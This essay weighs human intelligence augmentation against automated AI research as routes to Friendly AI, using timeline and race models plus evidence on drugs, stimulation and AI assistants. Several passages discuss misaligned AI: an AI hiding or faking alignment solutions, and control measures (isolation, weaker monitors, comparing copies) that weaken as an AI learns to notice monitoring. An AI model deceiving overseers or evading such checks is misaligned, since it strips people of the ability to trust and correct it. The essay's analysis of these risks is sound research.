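The deadline for building Friendly AI could come some time after the first superhuman AI researcher. A company might own an automated researcher with the wrong goals and still be able to read its messages, restrict its access to other computers and switch it off. The time left after such a researcher arrives depends on how quickly automated researchers can produce a much stronger AI, and on whether anybody learns to align that AI first.

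The speed of research also depends on whether AI does most of the work or all of it. If AI did a share *f* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work would double the speed, and automating 90 per cent would multiply it by ten, because people would still need the usual time for the last tenth. OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, and thinks a shortage of computing power may become more important. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress at Anthropic, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

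Some specialists expect little time between the arrival of automated researchers and that of unfriendly AI. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AIs might take over within six to 12 months on the present course. Neither forecast is certain, but the time-lag argument does not depend on anything so extreme. If automated researchers arrive in 2028 and unfriendly AI follows ten years later, the deadline is 2038. The augmented child would then be two years old, and the augmented adult, who would finish in 2047, would still have nine years of work to do.

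### The case for a method that may come too late

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic methods would be almost useless for this purpose if AGI came within 15 years. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that would probably take over the world soon after its creation, so the date it arrives is the deadline for building Friendly AI. But he argues that nobody should be confident it will come that soon. If there is a real chance that it will come much later, a method that takes that long to help may still be worth funding.

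His arithmetic is simple. Suppose that in every year that passes safely, the chance of reaching the deadline in the next one is *h*. The chance that a programme lasting *T* years finishes in time is then

(1 − *h*)^*T*

If *h* is 5 per cent, the deadline has an even chance of falling within 14 years, but finishing in 40 years instead of 50 still raises the chance of being in time by five percentage points. If *h* is 10 per cent, the deadline has an even chance of falling within seven years, and finishing in 40 years instead of 50 raises the chance of being in time by about one point.

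A constant yearly risk fits the evidence of 2026 badly, because most of the uncertainty is about whether present methods will keep working. The last row of the table therefore combines an 80 per cent chance that present methods keep working, with a risk of 25 per cent a year, and a 20 per cent chance that they stall, with a risk of 2 per cent a year. These numbers are illustrative.

| Yearly risk of reaching the deadline | Even chance by | Adult expert in time (21 years) | Child in time (43 years) |
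|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Mid-2040 | 34 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 10 per cent | Mid-2033 | 11 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 25 per cent, or 2 per cent if AI stalls | Early 2030 | 13 per cent | 8 per cent |

The mixed case has the earliest median, but an augmented child is about eight times as likely to be in time under it as under a steady risk of 10 per cent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that AI progress stalls. A person can therefore expect the deadline around 2030 and still think genetic augmentation has some value, if they also see a real chance that they have misjudged AI.

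If extra funding made the method available in five years instead of ten, the child's chance of finishing in time in the mixed case would rise from 8.4 to 9.3 per cent. If the method has a one in three chance of working, and the augmented people then have a one in two chance of succeeding, the funding adds about 0.15 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. With everybody's life at stake, this is equivalent to saving about 12 million people, which would justify a large budget.

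The calculation is too generous because it leaves out the chance that ordinary researchers would succeed in the same time. If the deadline is 40 years away and they would succeed 30 per cent of the time without help, augmented people who would succeed 50 per cent of the time add only 20 percentage points, and the benefit of the funding falls to 0.06 percentage points. That is still a large benefit, but when the stakes are this high, almost any project with a small chance of helping looks worthwhile, so the funding should be compared with other ways to spend the money. Benson-Tilsen argues that so few people work on augmentation that one more makes a large difference. He asks whether a reader would prefer to be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up augmentation.

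He doubts that augmenting adults instead would avoid the problem. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people already alive, but a researcher testing a new treatment on an adult brain may wait a year for one result from one volunteer. He expects adult methods to take decades too, unless they receive enormous investment. If he is right, the adult example's total of 21 years is optimistic, because it allows only ten for developing the method.

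### Whether his doubts about short timelines survive 2026

The value of all this depends on how likely AI progress is to stall, and Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why it might. He argues that AI improved so quickly mainly because developers trained it on huge amounts of human writing, so it is skilled where people have left many examples to imitate. On this account, present systems have little ability to produce good new ideas, and we can infer little from the recent pace about when they will gain it.

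The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with this. Claude had no existing proof to imitate, though it could draw on everything else mathematicians have written. Developers can also train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answers. Benson-Tilsen treats this kind of training as a supplement to imitation, but in mathematics it now looks like much more than that. He is still right that people learn from far fewer examples than AI does, but a system could be dangerous even if it needs many more examples than a child.

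He also expected that using AI in AI research would make little difference, because a shortage of programmers is not what holds up the most important research. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against this, since it measures how much the models improved, not how much code was written. OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers support him more. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes what they said about two models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff in charge of the main stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, one of them credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with important insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. A third had no confidence that people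 would stay ahead at generating ideas for long.

The best evidence for Benson-Tilsen's view comes from tasks without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress could stall if the last steps towards a superintelligence depend on this kind of judgement and models cannot learn it by trial and error. A 20 per cent chance of a stall is therefore defensible, though it was easier to defend before 2026. A stall long enough for a child to be conceived, grow up and finish the research is less likely.

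### Letting AI do the research

Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody will solve alignment in 15 years, so there is little anyone can do if the deadline is near. He therefore recommends preparing for cases where there is more time. Many people at AI companies disagree. They expect to have automated researchers soon and hope to use them on alignment, in which case the problem might be solved before any augmented person was old enough to work on it.

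The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared the plan to have AI do the alignment research first with "enhanced human labor", which includes whole brain emulation. The plan needs an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that is better than people at alignment research and safe enough to use for it. To build one, developers probably need at least some success in giving AI human-like values, which is part of the problem they want it to solve. Enhanced humans might have human-like values by default and still do alignment research better than anyone does now.

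Carlsmith also saw a difficulty for people who prefer the human route. If they think even an alignment MVP could not solve alignment, they have to explain why enhanced humans would do better. One possible explanation is that an AI might conceal a solution or offer a false one, while a person would not. Another is that humans could be enhanced far beyond the first useful AI, though that would take still longer. If the problem is too hard for any mind only slightly better than the best human, humans enhanced to that level would fail too, even if they were trustworthy.

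The AI route is much faster. Suppose superhuman AI researchers arrive at the end of 2027 and work ten times as fast as people. The ten years of research in the earlier examples would then take one year and finish at the end of 2028. In the table's mixed case, the deadline has a 64 per cent chance of being later than that. The augmented child's overall chance of success, after allowing for the method and the research, was 1.4 per cent. On these figures, AI is more likely to succeed unless its chance of solving alignment, given the time, is below about 2 per cent.

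The 64 per cent is probably too high, because an AI that does alignment research ten times as fast can also do the research that brings unfriendly AI closer. If the true figure is half that, the AI's chance of solving alignment would have to exceed about 4 per cent. Many people would put that chance well above 4 per cent, but Yudkowsky and Soares would not, for reasons that have little to do with speed.

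### Whether anyone could trust the results

*If Anyone Builds It* objects that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, because the problem is so hard that the best human researchers have made very little progress. Developers would have to trust that AI before they had the solution they need to judge whether it is trustworthy. The book also argues that they can't train an AI specifically to be good at alignment, because training needs correct answers to compare with and nobody has any. For the same reason, nobody could tell whether the AI's proposals were safe.

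Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who believed they were close to turning lead into gold. An assistant that proposed a thousand recipes would not have made an alchemist any better at recognising a correct one. Unlike an alchemist, a developer who is wrong about a superintelligence may not get a second attempt.

One reply is that developers may be able to use the work even if it is dangerous to trust. They can give an automated researcher a narrow task, keep it off the internet, have a weaker and more trusted model monitor it, and compare the work of several copies. They would then need to control the AI only while it worked, which is easier than making it Friendly. These precautions might well be enough for an AI near human level. They become less reliable as the AI gets better at noticing the monitoring, and the developers would still have to decide whether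 to build what it had designed.

Others reply that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. With the Riemann hypothesis, for example, nobody has to trust Claude or read 76,000 lines, because a simple program can confirm that every step follows from the one before. But a proof checker can't confirm that people have written down the right theorem. Mathematicians had agreed on exactly what the Riemann hypothesis said for more than a century. To get the same assurance about a Friendly AI, somebody would have to write down precisely what it means for an AI's goals to be good for humanity, and then show that the statement describes the actual machine.

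Much alignment research falls between these extremes, and people can check it by experiment. A researcher can plant a hidden goal in a small model, for instance, and see whether a new method finds it. AI should be useful here because it could try many more methods than people have time for. Its results might then help people align a slightly stronger AI, which could help with the next. Each step relies on the previous one, so an unnoticed mistake could pass from one generation to the next. This process may also speed up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that when AI helps to build its successor, each new generation leaves developers less time to check that it is safe.

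The evidence so far suggests that AI helps least with the parts of alignment that most need help. OpenAI's agents complete 79 per cent of their assignments to monitor training runs without assistance, but this is useful for training any large model, whatever its purpose. The researchers working on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both of the recent Astra models. The human working time OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment also rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. METR's unsuccessful tasks are more directly relevant, because designing evaluations is part of alignment research, and so is judging philosophical arguments about what an AI ought to value.

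If this pattern lasts, AI will shorten the time to the deadline more than it shortens the work on Friendly AI. It may not last, since Codex went from contributing no central ideas to contributing some within two months, though it did so in training more capable models, not in safety. But a better AI would also produce more convincing proposals, and people would not automatically get better at telling the good ones from the bad.

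Yudkowsky and Soares hope augmentation would provide that last ability, though they write that even a large number of augmented researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem.

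## Why a late start means outpacing all the world's other AI researchers

Augmented people could become experts before unfriendly AI arrives and still fail to build Friendly AI first. Other AI researchers will have a head start of years, and the augmented researchers will have to do most of the same work, plus the extra work of making an AI Friendly. They can finish first only by working much faster than everyone else, and the later they start, the faster they will have to work.

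### The speed they would need

A simple model, which comes from neither Yudkowsky nor his critics, gives the size of the margin. Suppose that ordinary developers work at a steady pace and will build an unfriendly AI in *D* years. If one unit is the work they do in a year, they have *D* units left today. A Friendly AI takes *k* times as much, or *kD* units. The augmented team starts after *L* years, so it has *D* − *L* years before the deadline. If it works *s* times as fast as the whole of the rest of the field, it can do *s*(*D* − *L*) units in that time. It finishes first only if this comes to more than *kD*, so

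*s* > *k*/(1 − *L*/*D*)

Suppose the rest of the world's AI researchers will build unfriendly AI in 20 years, and Friendly AI takes twice as much work. If the team starts after 15 years, it has five years to do what would take everyone else 40, so it has to work eight times as fast as all of them together. If it started today, it would have to work only twice as fast.

| Start, with a deadline in 20 years | No extra work (*k* = 1) | Twice the work (*k* = 2) | Five times the work (*k* = 5) |
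|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| After 10 years | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| After 15 years | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| After 19 years | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| After 20 years | No speed is enough | No speed is enough | No speed is enough |

The required speed grows without limit as *L* approaches *D*, and once *L* reaches *D* the team has no time left. Under the shorter forecasts of late 2026, the deadline comes long before any augmented child could start work, so the margin between *L* and *D* matters mainly if AI progress stalls.

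*k* is very uncertain. In 2001, Yudkowsky estimated that Friendliness would need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, which implies a *k* of about 1.1 and a required speed of 4.4. By 2004 he thought Friendliness was much harder than the rest, which implies a *k* well above two.

The earlier examples allowed ten years for research, which assumed that the team would work fast. If *k* is two and the deadline comes just after the team finishes, the augmented child's team, which starts after 33 years and finishes after 43, must work 8.6 times as fast as everyone else. The augmented adult's team, which starts after 11 years and finishes after 21, must work 4.2 times as fast.

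### What would change the margin

The model assumes that the team starts from nothing, though it could read what others had published. If *U* is the number of units of other people's work that it can use, the required speed falls to

(*kD* − *U*)/(*D* − *L*)

In the 20-year example, the rest of the field has done 15 units by the time the team starts. If the team can use all of that work, it needs to be five times as fast instead of eight. If it can use half, it needs to be 6.5 times as fast.

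In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky said that his institute would keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. Hanson doubted that a group could keep its secrets and still learn from its neighbours. He said that companies that move to Silicon Valley accept that employees will take ideas to other companies, because they gain other companies' ideas in the same way. Leaks from an augmented team would help others build unfriendly AI sooner. The team might also learn little from others, since the leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret and Yudkowsky suspected that neural networks were the wrong basis for a Friendly AI.

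Ordinary researchers might also have done some of the Friendly AI work, which is the extra 20 units in the example. If they have finished half of it, the team needs to be six times as fast as the rest of the field, or three times as fast if it can also use everything the other developers have done. If they have finished all of it, the team needs to be four times as fast, or equally fast if it can use the other developers' work. This is a strong reason for ordinary researchers to start early, as Yudkowsky advised, even if they expect augmented people to finish the job.

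Rivals who duplicate each other's work do not change the required speed, because *D* already depends on how fast they progress, but they do change how many people it takes to reach that speed. Suppose five equal companies share nothing and all do the same work, each completing one unit a year. A team that must complete eight units a year then needs the labour of eight companies, which is 1.6 times the labour of the whole industry rather than eight times. Having five companies also makes an early finish more likely. If each is equally likely to finish at any time between year 20 and year 40, a given company finishes in year 30 on average, but the first to finish does so in about year 23.

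AI labour makes the race much harder. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If the rivals get such AI in year 15, they finish their last five units in six months, and the team has to do its 40 units in the same six months. The team still has to work eight times as fast as its rivals, which is now 80 times as fast as the field worked when people did the research. The team could use AI too, provided it could trust the AI and the AI helped as much with Friendliness as with everything else. So far, AI has helped less with the hardest parts of alignment than with other work.

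AI might also help the team by speeding up the biology. *If Anyone Builds It* considers whether AI systems below human level could lead to medical technology that raises people's intelligence well past Einstein's. Yudkowsky and Soares think even these people probably could not solve alignment and safely build a superintelligence under the time pressure of an arms race.

### How many people that able already exist

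A small team could be eight times as fast as everyone else only if its members were very unusual. If IQ follows a bell curve and the world has 8 billion people, the number of people above each IQ level is as follows.

| SDs above average | IQ | People alive above this level | Effect of adding 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | About 250,000 | An increase of 0.04 per cent |
| 5 | 175 | About 2,300 | An increase of 4 per cent |
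| 6 | 190 | About 8 | About 13 newcomers for each person already there |
| 7 | 205 | Probably nobody | They would be the only ones |

Engineering a hundred people at four SDs would add almost nothing to the world's talent, because 250,000 people are already at that level. Most of them do not work on AI, but hiring a hundred of them would be far cheaper and quicker than engineering a hundred more. A hundred people at six SDs would outnumber everyone alive at that level, so no one could hire such a team today.

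The figure of eight people depends heavily on its assumptions. If the SD were 16 points instead of 15, about 74 people would have an IQ above 190, and if it were 14, there would probably be one or none. The bell curve is also untested at this level, and it is partly a convention, because test publishers convert raw scores to fit it. Since IQ only ranks people, someone who is one in a billion might do research twice as fast as a good scientist, or a thousand times as fast.

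### How productive each member would have to be

The answer depends on how much a field gains from having more people. Suppose a team of *n* people competes with a field of *N*, and the speed of research rises with the number of researchers to the power *λ*. If *λ* is one, twice as many researchers work twice as fast, and if it is zero, extra researchers make no difference. Each member of the team then has to be

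*m* = *s* × (*N*/*n*)^*λ*

times as productive as the average researcher in the field. For a team of 100 that faces 10,000 rivals and has to be eight times as fast, *m* is 800 if *λ* is one, 80 if *λ* is a half, and eight if *λ* is zero.

Scientists seem to differ enormously in productivity. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for an extra dollar of funding. Professors who expect to achieve more with the money should be willing to pay more, so the economists could estimate how productive each one expected to be. By these estimates, a professor at the 90th percentile of a broad field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The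 ratio was about 29 within narrower fields, after the economists had allowed for other differences.

If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve with the narrower spread, about one professor in 80 is eight times as productive as the average, one in 30,000 is 80 times as productive, and one in 200 million is 800 times. Bertolotti and colleagues found that the top of the distribution was closer to a power law, which would make the extreme cases more common. But they regard their estimates of the spread as upper bounds, because they measured professors' beliefs through hypothetical choices. They also could not separate a professor's ability from advantages built up over a career.

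Greater intelligence would produce only part of this difference, since productive scientists also have persistence, good judgement and luck. Suppose, as a guess, that intelligence correlates at 0.3 with the logarithm of productivity. A person six standard deviations more intelligent than the average professor would then be about 11 times as productive, or about 50 times if the correlation were 0.5. A hundred such people might outpace the world's other AI researchers if extra researchers add little to a field's speed, but they would fall far behind if a field's speed rises in proportion to its size.

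### Whether headcount or talent drives discovery

Some fields have added many researchers without speeding up. The density of computer chips has long doubled at regular intervals, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each doubling was harder than the last, so progress would probably have slowed without the additional researchers. An augmented team would also face the harder problems.

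A fall in the average researcher's ability may explain some of the decline. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, and if the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers would tend to be weaker. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) found that people who moved out of research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin were below average. Using a model based on such comparisons, they estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017.

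In an appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. They acknowledge that less experience, or the growing amount that inventors have to learn, could also explain this. Even if ability did fall by half, that would account for only a factor of two in the 18-fold increase for chips, leaving a factor of nine that talent does not explain.

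Ekerdt and Wu also treat talent differently from the formula for *m*. In their model, a researcher of twice the ability is worth exactly two ordinary ones, so a few very able people get in each other's way as much as a larger group with the same combined ability. If *λ* is a half, a team that has to be eight times as fast needs 64 times the field's combined ability, and each of its 100 members has to be worth 6,400 ordinary researchers instead of 80. Whether a small team has any chance may therefore depend on whether a very able person can do things that no number of ordinary people can.

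Yudkowsky thinks greater intelligence can outweigh greater numbers. He told Hanson in a debate that a billion squirrels could not compete with one human brain, and that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers but not twice as much progress. But differences between species are a poor guide to differences between people. Hanson argued that a firm's employees are useful both because they are intelligent and because they have learned particular jobs. Yudkowsky replied that the firm had needed very smart people to begin with, and guessed that a trading firm whose staff had IQs 30 points lower would fall in the rankings. He called 30 points a tiny difference compared with having new brain areas, but thought it had a large effect in practice.

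Citation studies give some support to the idea that talented researchers can far outproduce their peers. A team eight times as fast as the rest of its field combined would do eight-ninths of the field's work, so the share contributed by the most successful scientists is a useful comparison. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a study of 4 million authors in which the most-cited 1 per cent increased their share of citations from 14 per cent in 2000 to 21 per cent in 2015. In 2015 they averaged about 26 times as many citations as other authors, but the remaining 99 per cent still had nearly four-fifths of the total.

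The same article cites a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of 15.2 million scientists published every year from 1996 to 2011, but that this group accounted for 87 per cent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. However, the group has about 150,000 members, which makes it far larger than a small team, and many of them presumably run large laboratories whose staff do much of the work.

Citation counts also depend on more than talent. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (2023) points out that the concentration of citations among authors partly reflects how many papers they write and how they share authorship, and that heavily cited papers tend to attract more citations. But Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, found that citations had become more widely spread among papers over the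 long run.

### Small teams against large fields

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the team. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that the team played far better than its strongest member could have alone, and that Kasparov still won, after 62 moves and four months. He took this as evidence that people combine their abilities badly, because they can share what they know only through speech and writing. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, which made the evidence much weaker. An augmented team that kept its own work secret and read everyone else's would have the same advantage.

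Hanson's main example is a team that set out to augment itself. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart published a plan called *Augmenting Human Intellect*, in which a small group would build computer tools and use them to build better ones. By 1968 the group had produced the mouse and a working system of linked documents, decades before most people used either. But it never became radically more productive than other teams, and after it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, its members dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, and that an isolated team needs some other "huge" advantage to make up for not having one.

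Engelbart's tools didn't change his colleagues' brains, so his failure is only weak evidence about strong augmentation. Hanson's point about small insights is more serious. Building a superintelligence may require thousands of improvements in hardware, data and training methods, and the most capable people in the world might be little better at finding these than a large company with plenty of computers.

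Small teams have won when the problem was mostly theoretical or when they could build on a large field's public work. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly alone, and used results that other mathematicians had published. In 2018 a DeepMind team beat nearly a hundred other groups the first time it entered an international contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, using a public database that biologists had been filling for decades. DeepMind also had far more computing power than most of its rivals, so its victory was not due to talent alone. Successes like these are also easier to remember than the many failures of small teams. Even Wiles's first proof contained a serious gap that took him and a former student about a year to repair, and the builders of a superintelligence might not have that long to fix a mistake.

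Yudkowsky observes that an extra decade seems to help science much more than extra people do. He thinks the most likely reason is that scientific institutions work badly, a problem that a small, well-run team might avoid. He also considers an explanation that is worse for a team that starts late, which is that important discoveries may have to come one after another because each builds on earlier ones. In that case, the rest of the field gains little from its size but still has a head start. The augmented team couldn't catch up by dividing the work among its members, so it would have to complete each step much faster than anyone else.

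How much augmented researchers could shorten a step depends on what it involves. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where progress depends almost entirely on how fast people think, with astronomy, where researchers who thought twice as fast would still be held back by the shortage of telescope time. If more than an eighth of the work on Friendly AI was waiting for experiments that nobody could speed up, no amount of intelligence would make a team eight times as fast. Theory also takes time. Yudkowsky and Soares admire Einstein for working out general relativity from very little evidence, but it took him eight years, and the team in the 20-year example has only five.

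## What modest augmentation could contribute

A small team could work that fast only with strong augmentation, and the mid-2050s would be early for that. Modest augmentation, such as drugs, brain stimulation, mental exercises and AI assistants, is already on sale. It cannot make anyone more capable than Einstein, but it might help today's alignment researchers finish sooner.

### Yudkowsky's objection to small gains

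In the 2006 draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky contrasted raising an average person to an IQ of 140 with raising a Nobel laureate to something beyond human. He allowed that caffeine or piracetam, a drug sold as a memory aid, might make some people smarter. But he argued that neither would make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein, so neither would give humanity a new capability or raise the upper limit on the intelligence available for dealing with existential risks. He suggested that the time and effort might be better spent finding an extremely able person and having them work on the problem.

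If IQ scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 260 scores above 140. That is about 30 million people alive today, so adding one more doesn't require new technology.

The objection depends, however, on somebody being able to find the right people and persuade them to work on Friendly AI. Finding them looks fairly easy. Since 1972, American talent searches have given the SAT, a university entrance test, to children of about 12, and the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 of the high scorers into adulthood. Vanderbilt University (2006) describes a survey comparing 380 high scorers, tracked since the early 1980s, with people who in 1992 were graduate students in top-ranked engineering, mathematics and physical science programmes. The two groups were equally likely to hold tenure-track posts at top research universities, so the childhood test identified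 future academics about as well as the best graduate schools did years later.

Persuading such people to work on Friendly AI is harder. Medical Xpress (2016) reports on 259 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as adolescents in the 1980s and 1990s. By age 40, 37 per cent had earned doctorates and 9 per cent held a patent, but only 7.5 per cent were tenured professors. The rest may be a large pool of talent to recruit from, or they may prefer other work. Yudkowsky doubted that money could buy serious work on Friendly AI.

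He also assumed that only the ability of the very best researchers matters. If Friendly AI depends on one insight that nobody alive can have, small gains are useless. But if it depends on thousands of experiments and minor improvements, as Hanson thinks most technology does, then making ordinary researchers 10 per cent more productive would cut the time they need by about 9 per cent.

### Drugs, brain stimulation and training

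Researchers usually report the effects of these methods in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would equal three IQ points if it carried over to an IQ test, though most of the trials used narrower tests of memory and attention.

The best-studied drugs are stimulants that doctors prescribe for other purposes. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined placebo-controlled studies of people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, improved performance by 0.12 SDs across 14 studies. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved it by 0.21 SDs across 24 studies, mostly through better recall and sustained attention. D-amphetamine had no effect across ten studies. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), which pooled 19 trials of single doses, found a similar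 improvement of 0.10 SDs and no advantage in taking 200 milligrams instead of 100. On a generous reading, modafinil adds about two IQ points and methylphenidate about three while the dose lasts.

Research is more like a puzzle with a huge number of possible moves than like a memory test. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested the drugs on such a puzzle, the knapsack problem. Given objects with different weights and values, the player has to choose the most valuable selection that a bag can carry. Forty adults aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. Before each session they took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, in random order and without knowing which, and then attempted eight puzzles twice each.

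The drugs increased participants' effort but reduced its quality. Participants found the best selection about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that, but the average value they packed fell slightly. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo, without better results. On all three drugs, each move gained them less value, apparently because they began with a more random selection.

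People whose moves were more productive than average after the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. Chance can pull extreme scores back towards the average but does not normally push them past it. If research works the same way, stimulants would do most harm to the people most likely to solve the problem. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, though, because it comes from only forty people doing a hypothetical bag-packing task. It is also odd that the people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do badly on dextroamphetamine, since the two drugs act on the brain in much the same way.

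Electrical stimulation has effects of about the same size. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in which everyone did the same mental exercises, with either real or sham stimulation. Real stimulation added 0.19 SDs to working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time. The benefit was clear on tasks that people had practised, but smaller and not statistically significant on unpractised working-memory tasks. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* estimates that a single session explains at most 2.5 to 4 per cent of the variation in healthy volunteers' performance.

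Alternating current may do a little better at the right frequency. Lee, Lee and Kang (2023), in *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults*, found a small improvement across 56 studies of 1,797 people. But 48 of those studies gave only one session, so they provide little evidence about how several years of regular use would affect a researcher.

Mental exercises on their own improve little except the skills people practise. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses with almost 22,000 participants, covering memory exercises, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Participants appeared to gain 0.12 standard deviations on abilities only loosely related to the training. The gain vanished when Gobet and Sala counted only studies whose control group had also done some activity, and corrected for journals'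 preference for positive results. Practice helps with closely related tasks, and *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* reports a small gain in working memory, but there is no good evidence that such training makes people better at research.

Better drugs may be possible, because companies have hardly looked for them. Regulators license drugs to treat illness, so a company that developed one solely for healthy people would struggle to get it approved. For now, two or three IQ points is a fair upper estimate of what an adult can gain from existing drugs. Embryo selection already offers more, but the first people selected this way would not be old enough to work as researchers until about 2045.

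### AI assistants

A person working with an AI assistant can do things that neither could do alone, which is roughly what Engelbart meant by augmentation, although the assistant does not change the brain. The effects are much larger than those of drugs. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (Tao An, 2025) reviews the main experiments. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an assistant made 5,179 customer service agents 14 per cent more productive on average and the least skilled 34 per cent more productive, while the best gained very little. In another experiment, programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished a task about 56 per cent faster, and the less experienced ones benefited more.

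In a 2025 trial by METR, however, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it, although they believed it had made them faster. But the trial used tools from early 2025, which could handle only much shorter tasks than the models of late 2026. If METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is even roughly right, AI assistants now help expert programmers far more than any drug does.

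The value of AI tools to alignment researchers is less certain. An argues that AI narrows the gap between experts and novices on routine tasks but widens it on hard ones, where the user has to recognise a bad answer. The clearest support comes from an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks beyond the AI's ability, consultants who relied on it did worse than those who worked alone, and the less skilled were more likely to make this mistake. An's own observations cover only 10 to 20 colleagues at one software company, and he offers them as a source of hypotheses. If he is right, alignment researchers may struggle to recognise bad answers to their field's hardest questions, because everyone is a novice at those. AI systems also tend to agree with their users, so a researcher with a mistaken theory may get back a more persuasive version of it.

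Even a tool that helped everyone equally would not put alignment researchers ahead. If the deadline is 20 years away and an assistant doubles everyone's speed, the deadline moves to ten years away, and alignment researchers do the same 20 years' worth of work before it. Processes that AI cannot speed up, such as raising a child or passing a treaty, have half as much time. In practice the tool may speed up AI development more than alignment, since AI companies can use a new model before they sell it, and AI has so far been least helpful with the parts of alignment that nobody can check.

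### What small differences in ability are worth

Defenders of modest augmentation often cite its total effect on a population. The economist David Salkever estimated in 1995 that one extra IQ point raises a man's income by 2.1 per cent and a woman's by 3.6 per cent. Society may gain more than the individual, because other people also benefit from a new medicine or a better-run government. A general rise in IQ would have its largest proportional effect on the number of very able people. If everybody gained three points, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would nearly double.

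Differences in ability seem to matter even at high levels, so a physicist with an IQ of 150 might still gain from three more points. The best evidence for this is a study of precocious youths. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls, all in the top 1 per cent at 13, for 20 years to see whether differences within that group predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure at leading universities. Differences in ability at 13 did predict later success. Benbow had earlier compared the top and bottom quarters of such a group on 37 educational measures and found the top quarter clearly ahead on more than 90 per cent of them.

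Part of the explanation could be that higher scorers get into better universities. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) therefore compared participants from the first three cohorts whose highest degrees they could document. Among people with comparable degrees, those with higher scores before age 13 were still more likely to have patents and scientific publications.

*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2015) followed up two cohorts of children about four decades after talent searches had identified them as being in the top 1 per cent. They had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents, and 4.1 per cent had earned tenure at a major research university. The rate mentioned above for the top 1 in 10,000, 7.5 per cent by the age of 40, is about 1.8 times as high. On a bell curve, the average IQs of the two groups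 differ by about 19 points. As a rough estimate, if ability caused the whole difference in tenure rates and every point counted equally, each point would raise a person's chance of tenure by about 3 per cent in relative terms, and three points would raise it by about 10 per cent.

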